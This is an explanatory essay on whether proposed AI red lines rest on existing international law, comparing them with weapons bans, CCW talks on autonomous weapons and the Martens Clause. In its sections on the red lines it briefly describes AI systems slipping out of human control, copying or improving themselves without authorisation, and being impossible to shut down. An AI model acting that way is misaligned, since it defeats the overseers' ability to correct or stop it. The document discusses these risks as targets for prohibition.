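# Legal foundations for AI red lines compared with the humanitarian law behind weapons bans

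## What it means for a red line to have a legal basis

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence that its proponents want to hold in all circumstances. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have proposed several. One would ban autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Another concerns uplift, the added ability an AI system gives a person or group to make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Others concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it.

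A diplomat who wants a ban on autonomous weapons can cite the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, which already oblige armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, but one who wants a ban on uncontrollable AI has no equally obvious text to cite. In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that its development and use must comply with international law, but they named no rule of international law that requires human control.

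### Where international law comes from and whom it binds

International law has no legislature. Its sources are usually taken from the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which lists treaties, custom and general principles. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. It binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject, except those that persistently objected to a rule while it was forming. General principles are ideas that national legal systems share, such as the duty to repair damage wrongfully caused, and courts use them mostly to fill gaps. Judgments and scholarly writings help to establish what the law is, but they rank below the other sources.

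Much of what campaigners cite is not on that list. Scientists' declarations and companies' safety policies do not make law. Resolutions of the UN General Assembly and recommendations from UNESCO do not normally bind states either, though a lawyer may use the votes for them as evidence that a custom is forming.

Consent matters especially for an AI treaty because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A state can refuse to join a new treaty, but it remains bound by customary international law and by the treaties it has already ratified, which for the United States include the conventions on biological and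 chemical weapons. The practical reason to look for a legal basis in existing law is that a government that would never sign a new ban may already have accepted some of the same prohibitions.

With few exceptions, treaties place duties on states, and those duties bind a company only when its government turns them into national law. A German chemical firm may not make sarin because German law forbids it, and Germany must have such a law because it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. International criminal law applies directly to some private persons, but the International Criminal Court can try only human beings, not companies.

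For AI, the national half of this arrangement is weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, so it doesn't show what the law is where the leading laboratories are. It does suggest that most other governments would have to pass new national laws before an international red line could bind developers.

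### The law of war and the law of disarmament

Two bodies of law deal with weapons, and people often confuse them. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Disarmament law consists of treaties that forbid states to have, make or transfer certain weapons, in peace as well as in war.

IHL regulates how weapons are used. An army may store ordinary artillery shells without breaking any rule, but a gunner who deliberately fires one into a crowded market commits a war crime. Disarmament law restricts the weapon itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not keep a shell filled with mustard gas, even if the state never intends to fire it.

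The difference matters for AI because much of the danger that campaigners describe would arise in a laboratory or data centre in peacetime. IHL's great advantage is that it does not need updating for each invention. According to an analysis at Just Security, the ICJ affirmed that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use. An autonomous drone therefore falls under IHL as soon as an army uses it. But according to the same analysis, AI in general should not be treated as a weapon, and a language model that copies itself to another server is not obviously one.

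States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. Although they have good law to cite, they have not agreed on a ban. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

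### Three senses of "legal basis"

Someone who says a red line has a legal basis may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

- **Existing ban:** law in force already forbids the conduct.
- **Duty to act:** law in force obliges states to regulate or prevent the risk, without itself forbidding the technology.
- **Argument for a new treaty:** law in force supplies reasons and wording for a ban that states have yet to agree.

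Poison gas is a useful test case because the law on it was incomplete for most of the twentieth century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. Britain joined in 1930 but reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. From then on, a British general who ordered a first gas attack on another party to the Protocol would have broken an existing ban. The Protocol did not ban making or storing gas, however, and Britain lawfully kept large stocks of mustard gas through the Second World War. It also did not require states to act against private manufacturers.

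The Geneva Protocol supplied an argument for a new treaty. Its preamble recorded that the "general opinion of the civilised world" had condemned gas, and a diplomat could fairly ask why a state needed to keep a weapon so widely condemned. Progress towards a treaty was slow. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised to keep negotiating in good faith towards a ban on chemical weapons as well. This was a weak duty to act, since it required states to negotiate but not to give up their stockpiles.

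The ban on possession came with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It forbids making and keeping chemical weapons, and it defines them by the purpose for which someone holds a chemical instead of by a closed list. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention also requires each member state to impose the same prohibitions on people and firms in its territory.

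To establish that an AI red line is already law, a lawyer has to find a rule that prohibits the specific conduct by the specific actor. In 1935, for example, international law banned the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture. A legal duty to protect people from dangerous technology doesn't establish a ban either, because a state might meet that duty through licensing or inspections. Arguments for a new treaty are the weakest evidence of an existing ban, since almost any humanitarian text contains a phrase that can be used to support one.

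### The red lines under comparison

The best-known set of proposals comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign and launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The signatories want red lines that "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", so the organisers look to existing law as a basis. They leave the exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats and offer their list as examples, four of which matter most here.

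| Red line | What it would forbid | The campaign's category | Authority cited beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill people where "meaningful human control and clear human accountability" are absent | Use | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the two conventions | Behaviour | The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
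| Autonomous self-replication | Developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | Behaviour | A consensus of Chinese and US scientists |
| Termination principle | Developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost" | Behaviour | A set of civil society guidelines |

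The red line on autonomous weapons covers deployment and use, the stages that international humanitarian law (IHL) mainly regulates. Both lines on loss of control cover development, so a developer could cross them before releasing anything. In legal form, they resemble disarmament law much more than IHL.

The campaign's distinction between uses (what people do with an AI system) and behaviours (what the system itself does) also has legal consequences. The World Economic Forum (2025) made the same distinction. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, illustrates it with surveillance. A rule on uses forbids a police force to watch public spaces with AI, while a rule on behaviours requires a developer to build a system that will not track its owner's neighbours, even at the owner's request.

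Law addresses persons and states, so a rule on uses can apply directly to whoever deploys the system. For a rule on behaviours, a legislature must also make the developer answerable for what the system does. The OECD essay proposes that developers prove before release that a system will not cross the line, but concedes that for many systems built on large language models they "probably" cannot. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Loss of control falls almost entirely into the second category.

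Since the launch, the campaign has held six workshops in five countries. The organisers report that the same six risk domains came up independently in each: help with acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The workshops were less independent than this suggests, because one campaign convened them all. Their agreement still has some value, because the participants included officials and company researchers as well as activists.

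The signatories set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an international agreement with robust enforcement. In their list of next steps, the organisers expect only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them by that date. The UN's timetable is slower still. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but such a framework need not include any prohibitions.

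### Treaties for one line, experts for another

The campaign can cite two treaties in force on weapons of mass destruction, but only statements by experts on loss of control. The same gap appeared when 76 experts from 16 countries met in London in December 2025, at a closed-door session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, so it is not an accident of drafting. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion. On autonomous weapons, several participants wanted to present red lines as necessary interpretations of existing international humanitarian law, which supplies the legal authority missing from the campaign's own entry on those weapons. On weapons of mass destruction, several preferred to rely on the biological and chemical conventions and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to extend them to AI through court rulings, because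 a new treaty might turn out weaker.

The participants suggested many prohibitions to prevent loss of control, including a ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in real time. The summary names no treaty in support of any of them. It instead recommends that regulators hold companies to their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

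The scientific consensus behind the self-replication line dates from March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Beijing. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It also draws lines on power seeking, weapon development, cyberattacks and deception. Here too, the line on weapons refers to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, while the line on replication refers to no law.

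Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Enthusiasm at a meeting is not consent to a treaty, and it is weak evidence of customary international law. The scientists seem to have understood that they needed governments. In a later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they asked that developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines.

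The termination principle dates from the 2018 *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* by The Public Voice, a civil society coalition. The guidelines require an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it once human control is no longer possible. The campaign's version moves the duty to the design stage, which is reasonable because an institution that has lost control of a system may be unable to switch it off. Neither version explains where the duty comes from. The Public Voice writes in the explanatory memorandum that the obligation "presumes that systems must remain within human control", but a diplomat looking for a legal basis would need to prove that presumption.

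## Distinction, proportionality and precautions applied to autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that helped to bring about the Geneva Conventions, has tried to prove from existing law that humans must keep control of weapons. Its argument rests on three rules about how armies may attack. The rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions and has more than 170 parties.

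### The rules on attacks

The basic rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies almost anywhere, while a bus carrying troops to the front stops qualifying once it goes back to carrying schoolchildren. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection for as long as that lasts, and a soldier who surrenders gains it.

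The proportionality rule applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on the harm expected before the attack, so a commander who had good reason to expect an empty street does not break the rule if a family walks into it a second before the bomb lands.

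Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must also warn civilians where circumstances permit.

The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, but most of these rules bind them as custom. The ICRC's 2005 study of custom gives each rule a number:

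| Rule | Additional Protocol I | ICRC study of custom |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Rules 1 and 7 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | Rules 11 to 13 |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Rule 14 |
| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | Rules 15 to 21 |
| No weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | No separate article; follows from Article 51(4) | Rule 71 |
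| Legal review of new weapons | Article 36 | None |

The United States criticised the study's methods, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding on its own forces.

### The rules on weapons

The last two rows of the table concern the weapon itself. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The standard example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit London but was too inaccurate to hit a chosen factory there. An attack can be indiscriminate even when the weapon is lawful. Article 51(4), for example, forbids an artillery crew to shell a town without aiming at a specific military objective.

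Lawyers disagree about how badly a weapon must perform before it counts as indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) takes a strict view, requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Many military lawyers would consider a weapon inherently unlawful only if it had no realistic lawful use, a test that very few weapons fail.

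Article 36 imposes a duty to act, in the terms of the previous section, rather than a ban. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies in peacetime, before the weapon is used. Reviewers must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do, so the ICRC argues that a weapon needs a new review if its software changes how it selects targets.

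Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the Protocol gives no outside body the power to check the result. States that are not party to the Protocol may have no duty to conduct these reviews. In September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations.

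### The ICRC's argument

None of these rules mentions autonomous weapons. The ICRC gets from the rules to the weapons in three steps:

1. The rules on attacks require people to judge an attack in its particular circumstances.
2. Some autonomous weapons leave their users unable to make that judgement.
3. Nobody can therefore use those weapons lawfully.

The Protocol's wording gives some support to the claim that people must make the judgements. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in 1977 that could only mean human beings. The ICRC can also cite the CCW states' expert group on autonomous weapons, which declared in 2019 that human judgement is essential to lawful use.

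But the drafters of 1977 had no reason to consider any attacker other than a human. Their wording shows whom the duties bind, but not how much of the assessment a person must carry out, or when. Commanders already rely on radar, reports from subordinates and fuses that detonate by themselves. The ICRC accepts that machines may do technical tasks as long as a human determines whether the attack is lawful.

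Hardly anyone disputes that a human must answer for an attack, and governments that oppose a treaty broadly accept this too. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Türkiye said that references to human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Governments still disagree about how specific the human's judgement has to be.

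Much of that depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a drone circles for six hours and strikes five vehicles. If the whole flight is a single attack, a commander can judge it in fairly general terms at launch. The ICRC argues that each strike is a separate attack and that each begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, the commander must be satisfied at launch that every strike the drone might make would be lawful, whatever person or object triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time during the six hours.

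The ICRC acknowledges that views differ and presents this reading as an argument. Its best precedent is the CCW's amended protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The comparison is fair because a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, but a protocol on mines does not settle what "attack" means for other weapons. A state that rejects the ICRC's reading can also reject much of its conclusion.

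### What a machine can calculate

Human judgement would be less necessary if a machine could work out the legal answer itself. Of the three rules, distinction looks the easiest to automate, because software has become good at recognising vehicles.

Take an example with invented numbers. A weapon patrols a road network that carries 1,000 civilian and 10 military vehicles. Its classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles as military and correctly flags 95 per cent of the military ones. On average it flags 20 civilian vehicles and 9.5 military ones, so the civilian share of its targets is:

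20 ÷ (20 + 9.5) ≈ 0.68

About two thirds of the targets are civilian, although the classifier labels 98 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. The reason is that civilian vehicles are so common on these roads that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the few military ones. With the same classifier and less civilian traffic, the result changes completely:

| Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian share of targets |
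|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 2% |

A manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore cannot establish that a weapon is lawful. The commander also has to know who is on the road and whether that will change within the hour. If a column of refugees arrives after launch, the weapon's operating conditions shift from those in the bottom row to those in the top row. To keep the civilian share at 10 per cent on the busy roads, engineers would have to cut the error rate for civilian vehicles from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

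The law sets no acceptable percentage, and a mistaken strike is not automatically a violation. The test is whether the attacker aimed at a specific military objective and did everything feasible to verify it. A commander who launched the weapon over the busy roads, knowing these figures, would fail that test. Similarly, the ICRC says that sending an autonomous weapon after troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

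The example also supports the ICRC's opponents, because better sensors or use in an empty desert would improve the figures. Distinction is largely an engineering problem for targets such as tanks and warships, which are military by nature. It is much less so for a pickup truck that soldiers borrowed that morning, because the military use that makes the truck a lawful target cannot be seen from its shape.

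Proportionality is harder to reduce to a calculation. Software can estimate how many civilians a bomb is likely to kill, and some armed forces routinely make such estimates. But military advantage has no unit of measurement, and it depends on plans that the weapon's sensors can't detect.

A strike on an enemy radar next to a house would probably kill two civilians. On the eve of an air assault, destroying the radar might save dozens of aircrew. Two days later, with the enemy's air defences in ruins, destroying it would achieve almost nothing, and the same two deaths would be excessive, even though the radar and the house look exactly the same as before.

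Giving the weapon the war plan wouldn't solve this. Somebody would still have to decide how many civilian deaths destroying the radar would justify, and the Protocol sets no ratio. Reasonable commanders can disagree about what is "excessive" even when they agree on all the facts. They may also disagree about what to weigh, since several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole and not of its isolated parts. A programmer would have to settle that legal dispute before writing a formula.

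A commander can avoid the difficulty of calculating proportionality by restricting an autonomous weapon in advance to places where there are no civilians, because there is then no harm to civilians to weigh against the military advantage. The ICRC recommends this restriction, along with limits on where and how long the weapon operates and how many strikes it makes. The difficulty is a good argument for such limits, but it does not show that every autonomous weapon is unlawful.

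### Weapons that defeat advance judgement

The second step of the argument concerns particular weapons, and it is stronger for some than for others. Navies already use autonomous systems to shoot down incoming missiles. The user doesn't choose each missile to intercept, but knows well enough what will trigger the system, and a human supervisor can usually stop it. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, but it does not propose to ban these missile defences.

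The case against unpredictable weapons is strongest where the software keeps learning after launch, because the system that carries out the strike differs somewhat from the one the commander assessed. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to blind firing and concludes that the weapon would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature.

Opaque software alone is a less convincing reason to condemn a weapon. Lawyers accept that shells scatter around the aiming point because armies have measured the pattern, and a gunner need not be able to explain the chemistry of the propellant. A neural network whose settings no longer change could, in principle, be trusted on the same basis after enough realistic tests. Under the rule on indiscriminate weapons, the user must be able to aim the weapon and limit its effects. The ICRC goes beyond that rule when it adds that the user must be able to explain the weapon.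 Its better point is that an opponent will jam or deceive the sensors in ways that no peacetime test included, so the measured error rate may not hold in war.

Autonomous weapons are difficult to use lawfully against people because a person's legal protection depends on context and can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to shoulder it. States have not agreed on a signal for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. An army that sent out a swarm of drones unable to recognise surrender might also break Article 40 of the Protocol, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

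The ICRC concludes from this that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. This is a serious objection, but it is a forecast of how machines will perform in battle, and it could be wrong. Human soldiers also misread surrender, especially at night and under fire, and nobody concludes that infantry are unlawful. If machines came to recognise surrender more reliably than soldiers do, this part of the legal case would weaken. The ICRC also has ethical objections to such weapons that do not depend on error rates, but it leaves them aside in its position paper.

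### From an unlawful use to an unlawful weapon

If a weapon prevents its user from judging an attack in a crowded city, the user may not activate it there. The same weapon might still be lawful elsewhere, such as against warships on the open sea.

The argument therefore establishes an existing ban only on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict in the settings they are meant for. For other autonomous weapons, existing law puts duties on commanders and reviewers and gives reasons for a treaty. The ICRC writes that existing law "does not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. Since 2021, it has asked states to agree on new binding rules.

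The duty to take precautions also requires an army to compare the weapons available to it, a point the debate tends to neglect. An army cannot excuse its failure to stop a bad strike by saying that its weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a remotely piloted drone was available and would have let an operator abort, Article 57 may have required the army to use that drone instead. But if the autonomous weapon was the more accurate of the two, the same article would favour it.

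### "The law already forbids it"

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons have large advantages that can reduce harm. JURIST, a legal news service, reported from the Review Conference in November that the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change on its own.

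Three reasonable arguments support this view. A treaty with a fixed definition may be out of date by the time it enters into force, a problem that general rules avoid. A list of forbidden systems can also imply that anything not listed is allowed. And if autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate than the alternatives, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

Supporters and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can both appeal to the claim that humanitarian law already forbids these weapons. Supporters use it to argue that a treaty would impose no new obligations on law-abiding states, and opponents use it to argue that a treaty would be redundant. Supporters can answer that the law is unclear and needs a treaty to settle it, but opponents can then reply that the weapons must be lawful until a treaty exists. Supporters are vulnerable to this reply because, according to JURIST,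 most of the governments at the Review Conference maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

The argument that a treaty would be redundant holds only if states agree on what the general rules forbid, and they do not. The ICRC thinks these rules prohibit nearly any realistic use of autonomous weapons against people, while Russia sees no need for any further prohibition. Austria warned at the same September meeting that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law. A treaty would replace those interpretations with a common text, and it could add rules that humanitarian law lacks, such as a ban on manufacture.

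Landmines were always subject to the rule of distinction, but states still adopted special restrictions on them in 1980 and tightened these in 1996. In 1997, a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines altogether because general duties and partial restrictions had failed to protect civilians. The blinding lasers protocol of 1995 is the usual precedent for acting before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

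### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has had to write something both camps could accept. From 2024 to 2026 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how much of the draft came from existing law.

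The draft states that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and imposes obligations on people and states, "not on machines". The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and the use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians. It also requires their use to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. A paragraph that echoes the Martens Clause covers cases that no treaty mentions. A state that accepts the ordinary rules on attacks gives up very little by accepting these provisions.

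The main addition is a sentence saying that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Additional Protocol I contains no such phrase. The draft then says that states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

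It is unclear, probably on purpose, whether this sentence makes human control a new legal requirement. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, which suggests a new requirement. But the sentence makes control a means of complying with existing rules, so a government can agree to it and say that nothing has changed. The November 2024 draft was much firmer. It prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, but that prohibition was gone by December 2025.

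Human Rights Watch has complained that the prohibitions in the rolling text largely restate existing law, and the ICRC shares this concern. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which responded to a draft from July, the ICRC called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions so that it would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second, which had appeared in earlier drafts, would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wants both in a treaty because they go beyond what it can prove from the Protocol alone.

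In the final week of talks, the chair also deleted a paragraph from the December draft under which states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. This was the closest the text came to disarmament law. The explanation, recorded in a machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), was that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

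The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, Türkiye said that it regarded even the paragraphs that use "must" as reflecting only obligations each state already had, and that it did not accept them as expressing settled customary law. This limits how far the report can serve as evidence of custom. A lawyer who cites it to show that states now regard human control as a legal duty has to explain why Türkiye denied this while joining the consensus.

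### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where proponents hoped for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). JURIST attributes a similar figure, 98, to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, whose count included states open to negotiating as well as firm supporters.

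The opponents used the consensus rule to block that mandate. Under the compromise of 21 November, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Some observers and former military officials already want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could block the result.

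## The Martens Clause as an argument for a ban

An autonomous weapon that complied perfectly with distinction and proportionality could, without breaking the rules on attacks, kill an enemy soldier whom no human had ever considered. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think this would be wrong however accurate the weapon was. They turn to the Martens Clause to give that moral objection legal force.

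### A compromise of 1899

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states, which feared occupation, wanted them to count as lawful combatants. Martens suggested a declaration that the principles of international law would still protect people in cases the new rules did not cover. The conference put it in the preamble to its convention on land warfare.

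The modern version of the Martens Clause is in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. In cases "not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements", it protects civilians and combatants through principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Protocol does not define humanity or public conscience.

States meant the original clause to last only until they had a more complete code of the laws of war. Russia later told the ICJ that the clause was redundant because states had finished that code in 1949 and 1977. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, answers that the treaties of both years repeat the clause, and the 1977 negotiators moved it from the draft preamble into a binding article. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the clause is still in force, not what legal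 effect it has.

### A reminder, an aid or a source of law

On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that custom continues to apply where treaties are silent. Britain argued for this reading before the ICJ in the 1990s. It accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, but insisted that anyone who calls a weapon unlawful must identify a customary rule against it. According to Staiano (2025) in *Principles of Humanity*, Australia reads the clause the same way when it reviews new weapons. If this reading is right, the clause adds nothing to the case against autonomous weapons. No customary rule bans them as such, so their opponents would have to rely on the ordinary rules on attacks.

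On a more generous reading, the clause is an aid to interpretation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese wrote that lawyers should, when in doubt, interpret humanitarian law in keeping with humanity and public conscience. This could settle some disputes about autonomous weapons, such as whether several strikes by one drone are one attack or several. A lawyer following Cassese would probably count each strike separately, because commanders would then have to judge each one more specifically. The drone would remain lawful, but armies could use it in fewer places.

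Cassese also thought the clause changes how custom forms, so that states' beliefs about the law count for more and their practice for less. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this view in its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000. But Cassese presided over the trial chamber, so the judgment is hardly independent support. Even this relaxed test would require evidence that states widely believe autonomous weapons are already unlawful, but most governments that oppose the weapons are asking for new law.

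The boldest reading of the clause treats humanity and public conscience as independent sources of prohibition, so a court could declare autonomous weapons unlawful even if no treaty or custom prohibited them. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of the ICJ defended this view in 1996. He asked what rule of conduct the clause could contain if it were only a reminder of rules that exist elsewhere. He also noted that Belgium's delegate in 1899 had objected to parts of the draft convention but voted for them after the conference adopted Martens's declaration. Shahabuddeen inferred that the delegate expected the declaration to protect people by itself. That is possible, but diplomats also sometimes accept vague wording just to end a dispute.

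The ICRC has not been consistent about the clause. Staiano quotes it as treating the clause as an independent test that a weapon can fail. But in 2018 it acknowledged a debate over whether the clause is a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline. It had left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary law because the content was not "developed in sufficient detail". Paulina Rob, writing in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* (2025), thinks the clause should stay out of any new edition. Rob argues that it is a tool for finding and interpreting rules, not a rule about what armies may do.

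States and courts have never treated a weapon as banned by the Martens Clause alone. Mauri concedes this in *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, while defending the boldest reading of the clause. The jurist Theodor Meron offers a compromise, in which humanity and public conscience alone could outlaw a weapon, but only in extreme cases. Mauri objects that a source of law either binds or does not. This objection seems hasty, because a rule can always be binding and still apply to very few cases. Meron's version is the most defensible form of the bold reading, but it requires campaigners to show that autonomous weapons are an extreme case.

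### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

The best test of the clause so far concerned nuclear weapons, which could destroy civilisation. The UN General Assembly had asked for an advisory opinion on whether international law permits their threat or use in any circumstance. In its reply, the International Court of Justice (1996) called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". It held that the clause is customary law and therefore binds every state, and cited it as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. But the court did not choose between the readings of the clause, and it gave no example of a technology that the clause had brought under control.

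The judges looked for a complete ban elsewhere and did not find one. No treaty in force at the time prohibited nuclear weapons everywhere. The General Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use, but many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained, so the Court took them as a sign of "deep concern" but not as proof that states accepted a ban as law. In its 1961 resolution, the Assembly had argued from general rules that using nuclear weapons was illegal. The Court reasoned that if a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could have cited it. The Court also treated the policy of deterrence, under which nuclear powers reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, as evidence against a customary ban.

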